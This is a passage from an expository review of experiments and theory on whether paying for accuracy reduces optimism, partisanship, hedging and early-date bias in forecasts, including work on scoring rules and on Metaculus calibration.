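In the simplest version of the model, today and tomorrow each bring one unit of work, and a realist does one unit each day. If people disregard past effort, they are happiest overall, counting the comfort of anticipation, when they believe that only a third of a unit will arrive tomorrow. They then expect 1⅓ units in all, do two-thirds of a unit today, and face 1⅓ units tomorrow instead of one.

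In this model, speed pay makes the pleasant belief that a task will take little work more attractive, because it also means expecting a bigger payment. Accuracy pay makes that belief less attractive, because a rosy estimate loses money. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite the tax, anagram and origami studies as support. The support for the claim about accuracy pay comes from the published anagram study, which had groups of 15, and MacDonald's other groups behaved differently.

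*Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016), a later version of the theory, adds that people subconsciously know the true odds. If so, a large enough reward for accuracy should bring out the better estimate, even from people who sincerely believe the optimistic one. The flat-fee group in Sydney is hard to reconcile with the theory, since they expected more work than they got. The theory can account for this if people who must stay in a laboratory anyway gain little from expecting to finish soon.

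### Why the accuracy results conflict

Speed rewards shortened predictions in most of these experiments. The main exceptions were MacDonald's first study and the students who didn't know their practice times. Accuracy rewards produced estimates that were too short, too long or about right. Access to a clock explains part of this variation. In Sydney, people with accuracy pay slowed down on the last table and stopped when the time matched their estimate. MacDonald's students had no clock. If they relaxed because only accuracy mattered, they couldn't tell when they had passed their predicted time, and they overshot it. The same loss of urgency would make estimates look accurate in Sydney and too short in MacDonald's laboratory.

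An experiment that paid for speed and accuracy but gave participants no access to clocks supports this explanation. In *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019) had 93 people judge whether statements such as "48 is greater than 61" were true until they had 400 right answers. They did this in three rounds without being told how long they had taken. A control group of 27 estimated 577 seconds for the first round and took 741. Its estimates for the later rounds were almost right on average, at 634 seconds against an actual 655 in the second and 608 against 612 in the third. The experiment found no sign that people matched their pace to their estimates.

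The other two groups first answered whether the task would take more or less than a given time, 3 minutes for one group and 20 for the other. The question moved their average first estimates to 393 and 868 seconds respectively, although both groups then took about the same time. By the third round the gap had narrowed but not closed. The 3-minute group missed by 358 seconds on average in the first round, when a miss of 90 seconds was enough to lose the whole payment for accuracy. So a number someone else mentions can shift a paid estimate by several minutes. That is far more than the 51 seconds that separated the two schemes in the letter-checking experiment, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Lorko and colleagues also found that the average duration of completed tasks predicted new ones better than the participants did, whether or not they had heard a suggested time.

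The anchoring result suggests another reading of the 1997 speed prize. A student who took six minutes in practice and hears that finishing in four earns $4 may treat four minutes as a suggested estimate. Some of the optimism may have come from that number, regardless of what the student hoped. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because Byram's reward depended on other people's speed and the Sydney formula had no target.

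The form of the accuracy prize may also matter. In MacDonald's first study, only the three most accurate students won anything, and an ordinary, careful prediction was unlikely to win. In the second study, any prediction within 45 seconds earned a prize. The Sydney formula rewarded every second of improvement up to a generous limit. The prospect of having to defend a prediction, which MacDonald added in the second study, may also have made people cautious. Because MacDonald made these changes together, nobody can say which one reversed the result.

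Chance is also a strong possible explanation. With 12 or 15 people in a group, a few slow workers can move the average by a minute. In the first study, the group with only an accuracy prize was already 1.4 minutes slower than the group without prizes before anyone had mentioned money, which accounts for a good part of the 3.6-minute gap at the end. In the half of the second study that matches the 1997 paper, students with a speed prize had been about a minute faster in practice. Even the published errors of 1.37 and 1.11 minutes were not significantly different from zero. The Sydney groups were about three to five times as large, and each person gave three estimates, so their results deserve more weight, although they describe people who had a clock in front of them.

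### Predicting one's own performance

Payment can also affect people's forecasts of aspects of their performance other than speed. MacDonald describes a 1993 experiment in which Henry and Sniezek paid people for doing well at looking up facts in an almanac. The payment raised people's predictions of their scores but not the scores. Henry reported a year later that people who could earn money for a good result treated the request for a prediction as a request for a goal. If that is common, some optimistic estimates are goals rather than predictions, much as the software developers' estimates meant different things to different people.

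Students tend to overestimate their exam marks, and several researchers have tried offering them extra marks for accurate estimates. Hacker and colleagues found in 2008 that bonus points improved accuracy for only some of the weaker students. Lewine and Sommers offered up to three points in 2016 and found little difference.

Ruthig (2024), in *Improving accuracy in predictions about future performance*, randomly assigned incentives for accurate predictions. In the first study, 119 psychology students predicted their exam score a week in advance. One group was told they would gain two marks if the prediction came within 5% of their score, another that they would lose two marks if it did not, and the third received no offer. The groups overestimated their scores by an average of 1.9, 3.6 and 3.2 points respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance.

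Ruthig's second study involved 102 students who had already predicted their score on one exam and taken it. Ruthig then offered some of them a two-mark bonus, some a five-mark bonus and the rest nothing. On the second exam, students offered nothing overestimated their scores by 4.8 points, and those offered two marks by only 0.3. Students offered five marks overestimated by 1.7 points, which was not reliably better than the group offered nothing. Ruthig suspected that five marks seemed too good to be true.

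The averages allow another reading, since the offer seems to have left predictions almost unchanged while scores moved closer to them. Adding each group's overestimate to its actual score gives predictions of roughly 88 in all three groups, about what they had predicted for the first exam. The groups differed mainly in their actual scores. Students with the two-mark offer averaged 87.5 on the second exam, and those with no offer averaged 83.9.

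As soon as students had written their predictions, Ruthig told them they would get no extra points, so they no longer had a reason to aim for the predicted mark. The two-mark group may have studied harder because they had thought carefully about the exam, or they may have done better by chance. Neither explanation would mean that the prize made them better at predicting their marks.

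## Whether paying for accuracy removes bias about events outside the forecaster's control

Forecasters cannot make their predictions about a football match, next year's inflation or a rival company's invention come true by working harder or slowing down. Paying them for accuracy about such events can therefore change only what they believe or what they are willing to report.

### Football fans and their own teams

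Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested whether paying fans for accurate predictions would remove their wishful thinking. They chose American football because fans know the sport well, can't affect the result and find it out within days. Bookmakers also publish a point spread for each game, the margin by which they expect the stronger team to win, so fans have an unbiased guide to which team to pick.

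Early in the 2010 season, Simmons and Massey asked 770 fans to each predict the winner of one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest, the neutrals, predicted a game between two other teams. Simmons and Massey offered some people a $5 gift certificate for a correct pick and others $50, and had everyone type out the amount to make sure they had noticed it.

Fans picked their own team 81.0% of the time when offered $5 and 75.7% of the time when offered $50, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of those picks were reasonable, since 54.5% of the fans supported the stronger team, but comparing fans with neutrals accounts for this. Relative to neutrals, the odds of picking the stronger team were about 4.5 times as high among its fans and about a fifth as high among fans of the weaker team. A combined measure of the bias, where 1 means no bias, was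 4.8 for everyone and 4.1 for people offered $50.

A $50 prize may be too small to make fans pick against their team. If a fan's team really has a 40% chance of winning, backing it instead of the opponent lowers the fan's expected winnings by $10, which some fans might happily give up to stay loyal. Simmons and Massey therefore looked separately at 313 "true believers". These fans gave their pick a better than even chance, expected to be more surprised if it lost than if it won, rated their motivation to be accurate at the top of the scale, and said they genuinely believed the pick, although they could have answered that they merely wanted the team to win. The bias was weaker in this group (3.3 on the same measure) but still large. Simmons and Massey concluded that a small share of fans pick their team without fully believing in it and that most of the optimism is sincere.

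The experiment didn't assign fans their teams, so it can't show that wanting a win caused their optimism. A supporter who reads flattering news about one team all summer could overrate it without any wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, make this objection to studies that only link people's preferences to their expectations. They searched for experiments that had varied how much people wanted an outcome and found only 30.

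Most of those experiments involved games of chance. Typically, an experimenter tells the player what share of a deck is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, then asks whether the next card will be marked. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. Rewards for accuracy tend not to reduce this bias, but it usually disappears when experimenters ask for the probability of a marked card instead of a yes or no.

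Krizan and Windschitl propose that people who have to guess tend to guess the outcome they hope for. In card experiments, the bias is strongest when half the deck is marked. In later work with trivia questions, people favoured the answer that would pay them, but only when both answers seemed equally plausible. Paying for accuracy can't correct this, because someone who thinks two answers are equally likely expects to lose nothing by picking the one they prefer. Anyone who must answer yes or no to "will fusion power arrive by 2040?" may be in much the same position. Asking for a probability should help, although the evidence for that comes mainly from card experiments. For events such as competitions and stock prices, Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments, all of which asked for probabilities, and the results varied a good deal.

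### Paying partisans

Paying for accuracy has worked better against partisan bias. Democrats and Republicans each tend to describe the economy more favourably when their own party holds the presidency. Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013) describes two experiments in which researchers asked people factual questions and rewarded some participants for correct answers. The rewards shrank the gap between the parties' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. The rewards were small, and in one experiment, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, each right answer earned an entry in a prize draw, with an average chance of winning of about 1 in 100. The researchers suspected that unpaid respondents had been favouring their side with answers they didn't entirely believe.

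Those questions had answers people could already know. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, tried the same idea on forecasts. They surveyed 1,000 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election and 1,017 about two months after the inauguration, with roughly half taking part both times. Everyone forecast inflation over the coming year. A year later, one group would get a fixed $4 and the others up to $10, depending on their accuracy.

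Without pay for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% before the election to 11.6% after the inauguration, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties by about 70%, and the remaining difference between their averages was not statistically significant. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was "cheap talk", meaning answers that people don't believe but lose nothing by giving. They attribute the rest to motivated belief, and found it concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy or whose party was out of power.

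Greater care could also explain much of the improvement. Paid respondents agreed more with others in their own party and came closer to professional forecasters. Both changes would occur if payment made people think harder or look up the current rate, even if they had already been answering sincerely.

Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, found a similar effect but interpreted it differently. In the week before Argentina's October 2023 presidential election, when prices were rising by about 12% a month, 1,162 students and alumni of a public university forecast inflation, unemployment and exchange rates under each possible winner. All had a chance of winning one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could earn extra chances through accurate forecasts of the economy, and half through accurate forecasts of unrelated things such as football results and the weather, so the extra chances gave only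 the first group a reason to be careful about the economy.

Paying for accurate economic forecasts narrowed the gaps between what people expected under different candidates, mainly by making their forecasts for the candidates they opposed less gloomy. Telling people the current figures reduced the spread of their forecasts but not those gaps, so ignorance of the figures doesn't seem to have caused the bias. Marino Fages interprets the original gaps as motivated beliefs that pay can weaken, while Rholes and Wabitsch interpret a gap that shrinks under pay as a sign that people weren't reporting what they believed. In both experiments, people were offered the pay before they made their forecasts, so neither study can rule out the other's interpretation.

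Paying for accuracy doesn't always narrow partisan gaps. *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott, 2020) describes a registered trial in which researchers randomly varied whether Americans earned money for accurate predictions of future COVID-19 cases. They found no evidence that the money reduced the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' predictions. Peterson and Iyengar (2021, cited by Rholes and Wabitsch) found that pay cut partisan differences on topics such as climate change and firearm sales by only about a third.

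The football and partisan results conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Simmons and Massey compared a $5 prize with a $50 prize and had no unpaid group, while the partisan experiments mostly compared some reward for accuracy with none. If a small reward is enough to stop people giving answers they don't believe, the $5 prize would already have had most of that effect, leaving little for the $50 prize to add. A modest accuracy prize may therefore stop technology forecasters from expressing more optimism than they have, while a much bigger prize adds little.

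### A month's income for the right answer

Economists who doubt the importance of bias often argue that people would reason properly if enough money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Students attempted standard reasoning problems, first for no bonus and then for a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus exceeded a typical participant's monthly income.

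One problem concerned a medical test. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance, or just under 8%, of having cancer. Most people give a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is. Planners make a similar mistake when they ignore how long comparable projects took. Enke and colleagues also tested anchoring, which had distorted paid time estimates in the experiment by Lorko and colleagues.

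Students offered the large bonus spent about 40% longer on the problems but made almost as many mistakes as the others. Error rates stayed between 40% and 90%. Performance clearly improved only on a short test of questions with a tempting wrong answer, where a bit more thought can be enough. Before seeing the results, 68 economists and graduate-trained students predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

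The students had no preferred answer, so we can learn little about wishful thinking from the experiment. It is good evidence against the idea that forecasters would use the right method if they were paid enough, because the students tried harder and still didn't know how to solve the problems. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), 208 academics forecast how hard online workers would work under 15 different incentives. Online workers who made the same forecasts were more accurate if they spent longer on them, but there was less sign of this among the academics. This comparison is weaker evidence because the forecasters weren't randomly assigned more time or pay.

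### When explaining the reward makes reports worse

The quadratic scoring rule gives risk-averse forecasters an unintended reason to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, because doing so narrows the gap between their rewards if the event happens and if it doesn't. To remove this incentive, economists devised a version that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who only wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

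Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, gave this rule to undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each round the computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the probability that it had picked the red one. They merely had to report that probability back. The prize was $8. All were told that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning it, and some also saw their exact chances for every report they considered. For a student who knows the probability of red is 80%, three of the options look like this:

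| Report | Chance of the prize if the urn is red | Chance if it is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting a 70% chance of red instead of 80% raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the result is blue and lowers it by only 5 if the result is red. Because red is four times as likely, the change lowers the overall chance of winning, but only by one percentage point, and the 15-point gain is easier to see. One student explained afterwards that sticking to 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whatever happened.

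Students who saw these figures gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and most of the difference came from reports shifted toward 50%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports but did not eliminate them. In another group, who learned their chances only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the same data and confirmed the shift toward 50%.

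Telling participants the details of the scoring rule can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women and entered more competitions. They found the same confidence gap as the original study when they left out those details, but the gap disappeared when they included them.

For timelines, a pull toward 50% would spread a forecast over a wider range of dates. Someone who believes that a technology has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060 might report 20%, 50% and 80%. The median date would still be 2040, but the forecaster would seem optimistic to a reader who looks only at the 2030 figure and pessimistic to one who looks only at the 2060 figure. So a paid panel's high probabilities for near dates may partly reflect the scoring rule.

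### How a stake in the event changes an honest score

The Pittsburgh students had no reason to care which urn the computer picked, but people who forecast technologies often care about the outcome because they own shares or fear for their jobs. If they also dislike risk, a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs.

A small change in the report shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r* under a quadratic score. Raising the report slightly earns extra money in proportion to 1 − *r* if the event happens and loses money in proportion to *r* if it doesn't. The forecaster's wealth will be *W*₁ if the event happens and *W*₀ if it doesn't. Let *u*′(*W*) stand for the marginal utility of wealth, meaning how much one more dollar matters to someone with wealth *W*. The best report is the one where the expected gain from raising it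 equals the expected loss:

*p*(1 − *r*) *u*′(*W*₁) = (1 − *p*) *r* *u*′(*W*₀)

Rearranging gives the reported odds:

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*W*₁)/*u*′(*W*₀)

When the score's payments are small compared with the forecaster's wealth, the best report depends on how much an extra dollar matters to the forecaster if the event happens and if it doesn't. If it matters equally in both cases, the honest report is best. If the event would make the forecaster rich, an extra dollar matters less when it happens, so the forecaster does best by reporting odds lower than the true odds.

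A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth. If a shareholder's wealth will double if a technology arrives by 2035, and the shareholder believes the chance of that is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the shareholder will report half those odds, 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance. The table gives the best report for other beliefs and stakes.

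| True belief | Report if wealth would double | Report if wealth would grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% |

The shareholder is using the score as insurance against the technology not arriving. With a quadratic score worth up to $100, an honest forecast of 50% earns $75 either way. A forecast of 33% earns about $56 if the technology arrives and $89 if it doesn't. Compared with the honest forecast, it loses $19 when the shareholder is rich and gains $14 when the shareholder is not. The average loss is $2.78, a reasonable price for having more money in the worse case.

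So hedging makes a shareholder's forecast later than the shareholder's belief, which is the opposite of hype. A worker whose wealth would halve if the technology arrived has the reverse incentive, and would report 67% when they believed 50%. Hedging might also explain part of the small drop in loyalty among football fans at $50, since a few may have bet on the opposing team as consolation for a defeat. The great majority still backed their own team, so they stood to lose both the prize and the game.

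Few people would go to this trouble over a couple of dollars. They also have simpler ways to reduce risk, such as selling some of the shares if they are free to.

### Testing the hedge with dice

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010; journal version 2013) tested how people with a stake in an event report its probability. The participants were 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They judged the probabilities of 30 events involving the roll of two ten-sided dice, such as a number between 1 and 25 coming up. The true probabilities were known and ranged from 3% to 90%, so any misreporting was visible.

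The main group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9, under a quadratic score. Its members reported probabilities too close to 50%, as expected of people who dislike risk. Multiplying the payments by ten, to a maximum slightly above a graduate's monthly starting salary, strengthened this bias. Another group received a flat fee and imagined that the larger payments were real. Their reports were closer to the truth on average but more erratic.

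Two other groups had a stake in the outcome, a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. As the theory predicts, they reported lower probabilities than the main group, especially for likely events, and the larger bonus had the larger effect. But the effect was smaller than predicted. In theory, participants with the 8,000-franc bonus should have understated every probability, yet they overstated those below about 39%.

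Armantier and Treich also let some participants hedge for themselves by betting up to 2,000 francs on the event. A winning bet paid twice the stake in one group and four times the stake in another. In theory, participants in the first group should report 50% across a middle range of true probabilities and adjust their bets instead. The experimenter could then learn almost nothing about their beliefs from the reports. In the experiment, reports still rose with the true probability, but people who bet heavily on likely events also understated the chances of those events, using the score to insure the bet.

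These results are the best evidence that people hedge their forecasts, though less than they would in theory. The small stakes may have made the effect weaker than it would be outside the laboratory, or the simple, repeated format may have made it stronger. Armantier and Treich expect severe distortions in practice, where a forecaster's stake in the stock market or in the future of an industry can be far larger than any payment for a forecast.

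The obvious remedies work poorly outside a laboratory. Paying in chances of a prize, as in Pittsburgh, removes the incentive to hedge only if the forecaster's stake also takes that form, and company shares don't. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that a broad class of payment methods can't recover unbiased beliefs when the experimenter doesn't know the forecaster's stakes. Armantier and Treich suggest that unpaid questions may sometimes be better for researchers who would accept more noise in return for less bias. That advice suits questions about dice, but the partisan surveys suggest it would be poor advice for subjects on which people enjoy taking sides.

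### When a higher figure is itself worth money

Hedgers care whether the event happens, but other forecasters gain when people expect it to happen. For example, the promoters Flyvbjerg describes gain when an optimistic schedule wins funding. These forecasters benefit from the published forecast itself, so they have this incentive even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose that raising the published probability from 0 to 1 would earn a forecaster *k* dollars, in proportion for smaller increases, and that a quadratic score pays up to *b* dollars. A report of *r* then earns *kr* from the audience and, on average, loses *b*(*r* − *p*)² compared with an honest report. At the best report, the last small increase earns exactly as much from the audience as it loses in the score, so *k* = 2*b*(*r* − *p*), and

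*r* = *p* + *k*/(2*b*)

up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose a consultant believes that a new battery has a 30% chance of reaching the market by 2030. Clients pay more for exciting forecasts, and each extra percentage point earns the consultant $2, so *k* is $200. The accuracy score pays up to $1,000. The consultant earns the most by reporting 0.30 + 200/2,000, or 40%. Exaggerating by ten points earns $20 more from clients and lowers the expected score payment by $10. Doubling the maximum score payment to $2,000 would halve the exaggeration to five points.

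This formula can be used to calculate how large an accuracy prize would have to be. If each extra percentage point of public confidence were worth $10,000 to a company's founder, *k* would be $1 million, and keeping the exaggeration to one percentage point would take a prize worth up to $50 million. With a $1,000 prize, the founder would report 100%, or as much as the audience would believe. The formula assumes that listeners take the number at face value. Listeners who knew *k* and *b* could subtract the exaggeration, but they seldom know either.

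Someone who owns shares may have an incentive to hedge by forecasting a later date and another to promote the shares by forecasting an earlier one. Hedging has a limit however small the payment for accuracy is. A shareholder who believes the technology has a 50% chance of arriving, and whose wealth would double if it did, never has a reason to report less than 33%. Exaggeration to please an audience, however, keeps growing as the payment shrinks. If the shares rise whenever outsiders expect the technology sooner, a modest payment for accuracy is therefore likely to leave the forecast too early.

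### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned accuracy pay to people forecasting when a technology will arrive or how fast AI will progress. The inflation and election studies come closest, but they cover about a year at most and concern subjects with official statistics.

An experiment to test this wouldn't be difficult to start. Researchers could ask a panel of experts for the probability that AI systems will reach specified results within a year, and randomly choose which members earn money for accuracy. They could also record each member's employer and shareholdings, to see whether pay changes the forecasts of people with a stake in the outcome more than those of other members. A year later they would know whose forecasts had been more accurate.

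The effect of paying for accuracy is harder to test on forecasts of events decades away, partly because a reward that arrives so late may not motivate anyone. Researchers could still see immediately whether the promise of payment changed the dates people gave. If paid experts gave later dates than unpaid ones, that would suggest that some unpaid experts give earlier dates than they would bet on, or that they hadn't thought very hard, but it wouldn't show whose dates were right.

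## Why scores paid when an event happens favour early dates

A distant reward can also bias a forecast if the payment date depends on the outcome. Suppose someone gives the probability that a fusion power plant will open by 2045. If a plant opens in 2031, the organisers can score the forecast and pay for it that year. If none opens, they must wait until 2045. Most people prefer to be paid sooner, so they care more about scoring well if a plant opens early than if none opens by 2045. Hoga and Lehmann showed that this preference gives forecasters a reason to report early dates, even under a proper scoring rule.

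### Two decades and one question

Hoga and Lehmann begin with a best-of-three match in which Alice has already won the first game against Bob. A forecaster gives the probability that she will win the match. She can win it in the second game, in which case the forecaster gets paid at once, but she can lose it only in the third.

A technology with a deadline has the same structure. Let *p* be the forecaster's true probability that it will arrive within 20 years, and let *q* be the part of *p* that falls in the first decade. The organisers pay a quadratic score at the end of the decade in which they learn the answer. The forecaster values money paid after ten years at 1 + *d* times the same money paid after twenty. If the forecaster reports *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the technology arrives and (0 − *r*)² if it doesn't. Weighted by the value of the payment date, the expected penalty is

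(*p* + *qd*)(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

which is smallest when

*r* = (*p* + *qd*)/(1 + *qd*)

The best report is higher than the true belief unless the forecaster is indifferent to delay (*d* = 0) or the event can't happen early (*q* = 0), in which case the two are equal.

Suppose the forecaster gives the technology a 30% chance of arriving in the first decade and a 20% chance in the second, so *p* is 50%. At 5% a year, money paid ten years earlier is worth 1.63 times as much, so *d* is 0.63 and the best report is 58%. In effect, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of a payment made when that outcome is known, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The same procedure gives the best report under any strictly proper rule.

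The wording of the question determines whether the reported number goes up or down. Asked for the probability that the technology will *not* arrive within 20 years, the same forecaster would do best to say 42% instead of 50%. Both answers make an early arrival look more likely than the forecaster believes. The direction of the shift is unclear for events that can also be ruled out early. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of whether a certain person will succeed a chief executive, because the candidate could get the job early or die early.

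### A whole distribution of dates

Hoga and Lehmann then prove a general result for forecasters who give a probability for every date. Let *T* be the date of the event, or the deadline if the event hasn't happened by then. Let *F*(*t*) be the forecaster's true probability that it will have happened by time *t*, and *G*(*t*) the best probability to report. The forecaster discounts at a yearly rate *δ*, so a payment at time *T* is worth e^(−*δT*) of its face value today. If the organisers pay the continuous ranked probability score as soon as the event happens, or at the deadline, then

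*G*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) × E[e^(−*δT*) | *T* ≤ *t*] / E[e^(−*δT*)]

where E[...] means an average over the possible dates. The top of the fraction is the average value of the payment if the event happens by time *t*, and the bottom is its average value overall. Payments for events that happen by *t* come sooner than average, so the fraction is never less than 1. For every date, the best report therefore makes it at least as likely as the forecaster believes that the event will have happened by then. The theorem holds for any form of discounting in which later payments are never worth more than earlier ones. A forecaster with no patience at all would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

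If an event is certain to happen within 20 years and is equally likely at every moment in that period, the honest median forecast is 10 years. The table shows the reported median with the highest expected discounted payoff at three discount rates.

| Event happens within | True belief | Best report at 2% | Best report at 5% | Best report at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 29% | 35% | 46% |
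| 10 years | 50% | 55% | 62% | 73% |
| 15 years | 75% | 79% | 83% | 90% |
| Median | 10 years | 9.0 years | 7.6 years | 5.7 years |

At a 5% discount rate, the forecaster gains by reporting a median 2.4 years earlier than their true estimate. The gain is small, because the misreport lowers the present value of the expected penalty by only about 5%. A forecaster who values honesty might well forgo it. Hoga and Lehmann cite research showing that many people do care about honesty, and they expect forecasters to compromise by shading their reports a little.

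### Early dates without impatience

The way forecasting sites average scores can also create this bias. Many sites let people update a forecast every day, then average the daily scores. If a question closes early, the average covers fewer days, so each day counts for more.

Suppose a question stays open for up to two days. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first day, a 20% chance at the end of the second, and a 60% chance of not happening. If it happens on the first day, that day's forecast determines the whole score. Otherwise it determines half. The forecaster's best first-day report is 50%, although the true probability that the event happens within the two days is 40% and the forecaster doesn't mind waiting. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved that the score used by Good Judgment Open and several other forecasting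 sites was improper, and found that a forecaster could sometimes gain by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 to explain why the site keeps counting the days after an early close, each with a score of zero. Before the deadline, the question can only resolve as yes, so without the zeros people could gain by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering the figure near the deadline. The zeros give each day a fixed weight, but forecasters still receive their points sooner if the event happens early.

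### The Metaculus test

Hoga and Lehmann used Metaculus to test whether forecasters respond to the timing of rewards. They classified 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 concerned time-fixed events, whose answer would come on a known date, as with control of the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 concerned time-varying events, which could happen early but could be ruled out only at the deadline, such as Emmanuel Macron dissolving the French National Assembly before the end of his term. The researchers left the other questions out of the main analysis.

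Hoga and Lehmann could not observe forecasters' true expectations, so they looked at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, time-fixed events happened 23.2% of the time and time-varying events 17.1%.

The two sets of questions also differ in topic. Elections made up a quarter of the forecasts on time-fixed events but under 3% of those on time-varying events, while technology was about three times as common among the time-varying forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to balance 80 topic labels. They also compared each forecaster's forecasts on the two kinds of question, in case different people were drawn to different kinds. This comparison covered the 202 forecasters who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind, and who made 215,581 forecasts between them.

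The table gives the average forecast for events that happened with a given frequency, calculated from Hoga and Lehmann's fitted lines.

| How often the events happened | Forecast, time-fixed | Forecast, time-varying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The impossible last figure comes from fitting a straight line, so the high end of the table is only a rough guide. At lower frequencies, forecasts were a little too high for time-fixed events and higher still for time-varying ones. Hoga and Lehmann calculate that removing the extra bias would improve the accuracy of the time-varying forecasts by at least 3.5%. Most of these forecasts earned points and no money, so a small reputational stake may be enough to shift them.

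Hoga and Lehmann also had to remove questions whose deadlines were still to come, because the data could include them only if the event had already happened. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, gives the example of the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which was already in the data in August 2024 although the question's deadline was September 2026. Only 35 of the 2,018 questions were such early cases, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

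Technology forecasts look too late when they are judged only by the milestones already reached. Lehmann showed in a simulation of 100,000 events that this selection would affect even a perfect forecaster. To avoid it, Lehmann recommends asking for a probability for each period, so that the forecast can be scored on the periods that have passed. Paying for those periods as soon as the event happens would still reward impatient forecasters for giving early dates.

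### How strong the evidence is

Nobody randomly assigned the Metaculus questions, so the two kinds of question may differ in ways that topic labels don't capture. Hoga and Lehmann found that the result hardly changed when they balanced the topics or compared forecasters with themselves. The gap was also similar when they kept only each person's first or last forecast on a question. These checks make it unlikely that the subject of the questions or the choice of forecasters explains the gap.

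A harder objection is that people may overestimate how likely things are to change. Most time-varying questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, so this bias would produce the same pattern even if forecasters didn't care when they received their points. Hoga and Lehmann tested this with 197 questions about events that could be ruled out early, such as Germany winning the 2018 World Cup. Discounting should make those forecasts too low, and on average they were lower than forecasts of time-fixed events. But the pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about sports competitions, where people may have other forecasting habits. The best test would be to randomly assign forecasters to opposite versions of the same question, for example asking half whether a treaty will survive the year and the other half whether it will collapse.

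The size of the gap also suggests that discounting isn't the whole explanation. In Hoga and Lehmann's theory, the reported odds equal the true odds multiplied by how much more the forecaster values points for a yes than points for a no. If the time-fixed forecasts are the honest baseline, the rise from 32.9% to 36.4% implies that forecasters valued points for a yes about 17% more. Yet half the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, so points for a yes would usually have come only a few months earlier than points for a no. A 17% difference over so short a time implies far steeper discounting than 5% a year. Some people may be that impatient for points, but overestimating change could easily account for part of the gap.

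Hoga and Lehmann interpret the short horizons differently. They argue that discounting matters more the longer people wait, so it should distort forecasts more for distant events, few of which had been resolved. They add that some forecasters may not have known how the scoring worked. Their argument is sound if discounting is the cause, but their data support it only slightly. The gap was a little larger for people's first forecasts than for their last, but the difference was well within the margin of error. They warn against applying their estimate to other settings and recommend a controlled experiment.

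Time preferences may partly explain why experts' forecasts of technological milestones tend to be too early, a tendency Gunther Tichy reported in 2004. Even without formal scoring, a pundit who predicts a breakthrough on social media gets credit as soon as it happens. The extra attention that goes to people who predict extreme events has a similar effect. The theory also covers unwelcome events, so it predicts that people will expect wars and disasters too soon.

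### Changing when or how much forecasters are paid

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies and conclude that each has a serious drawback.

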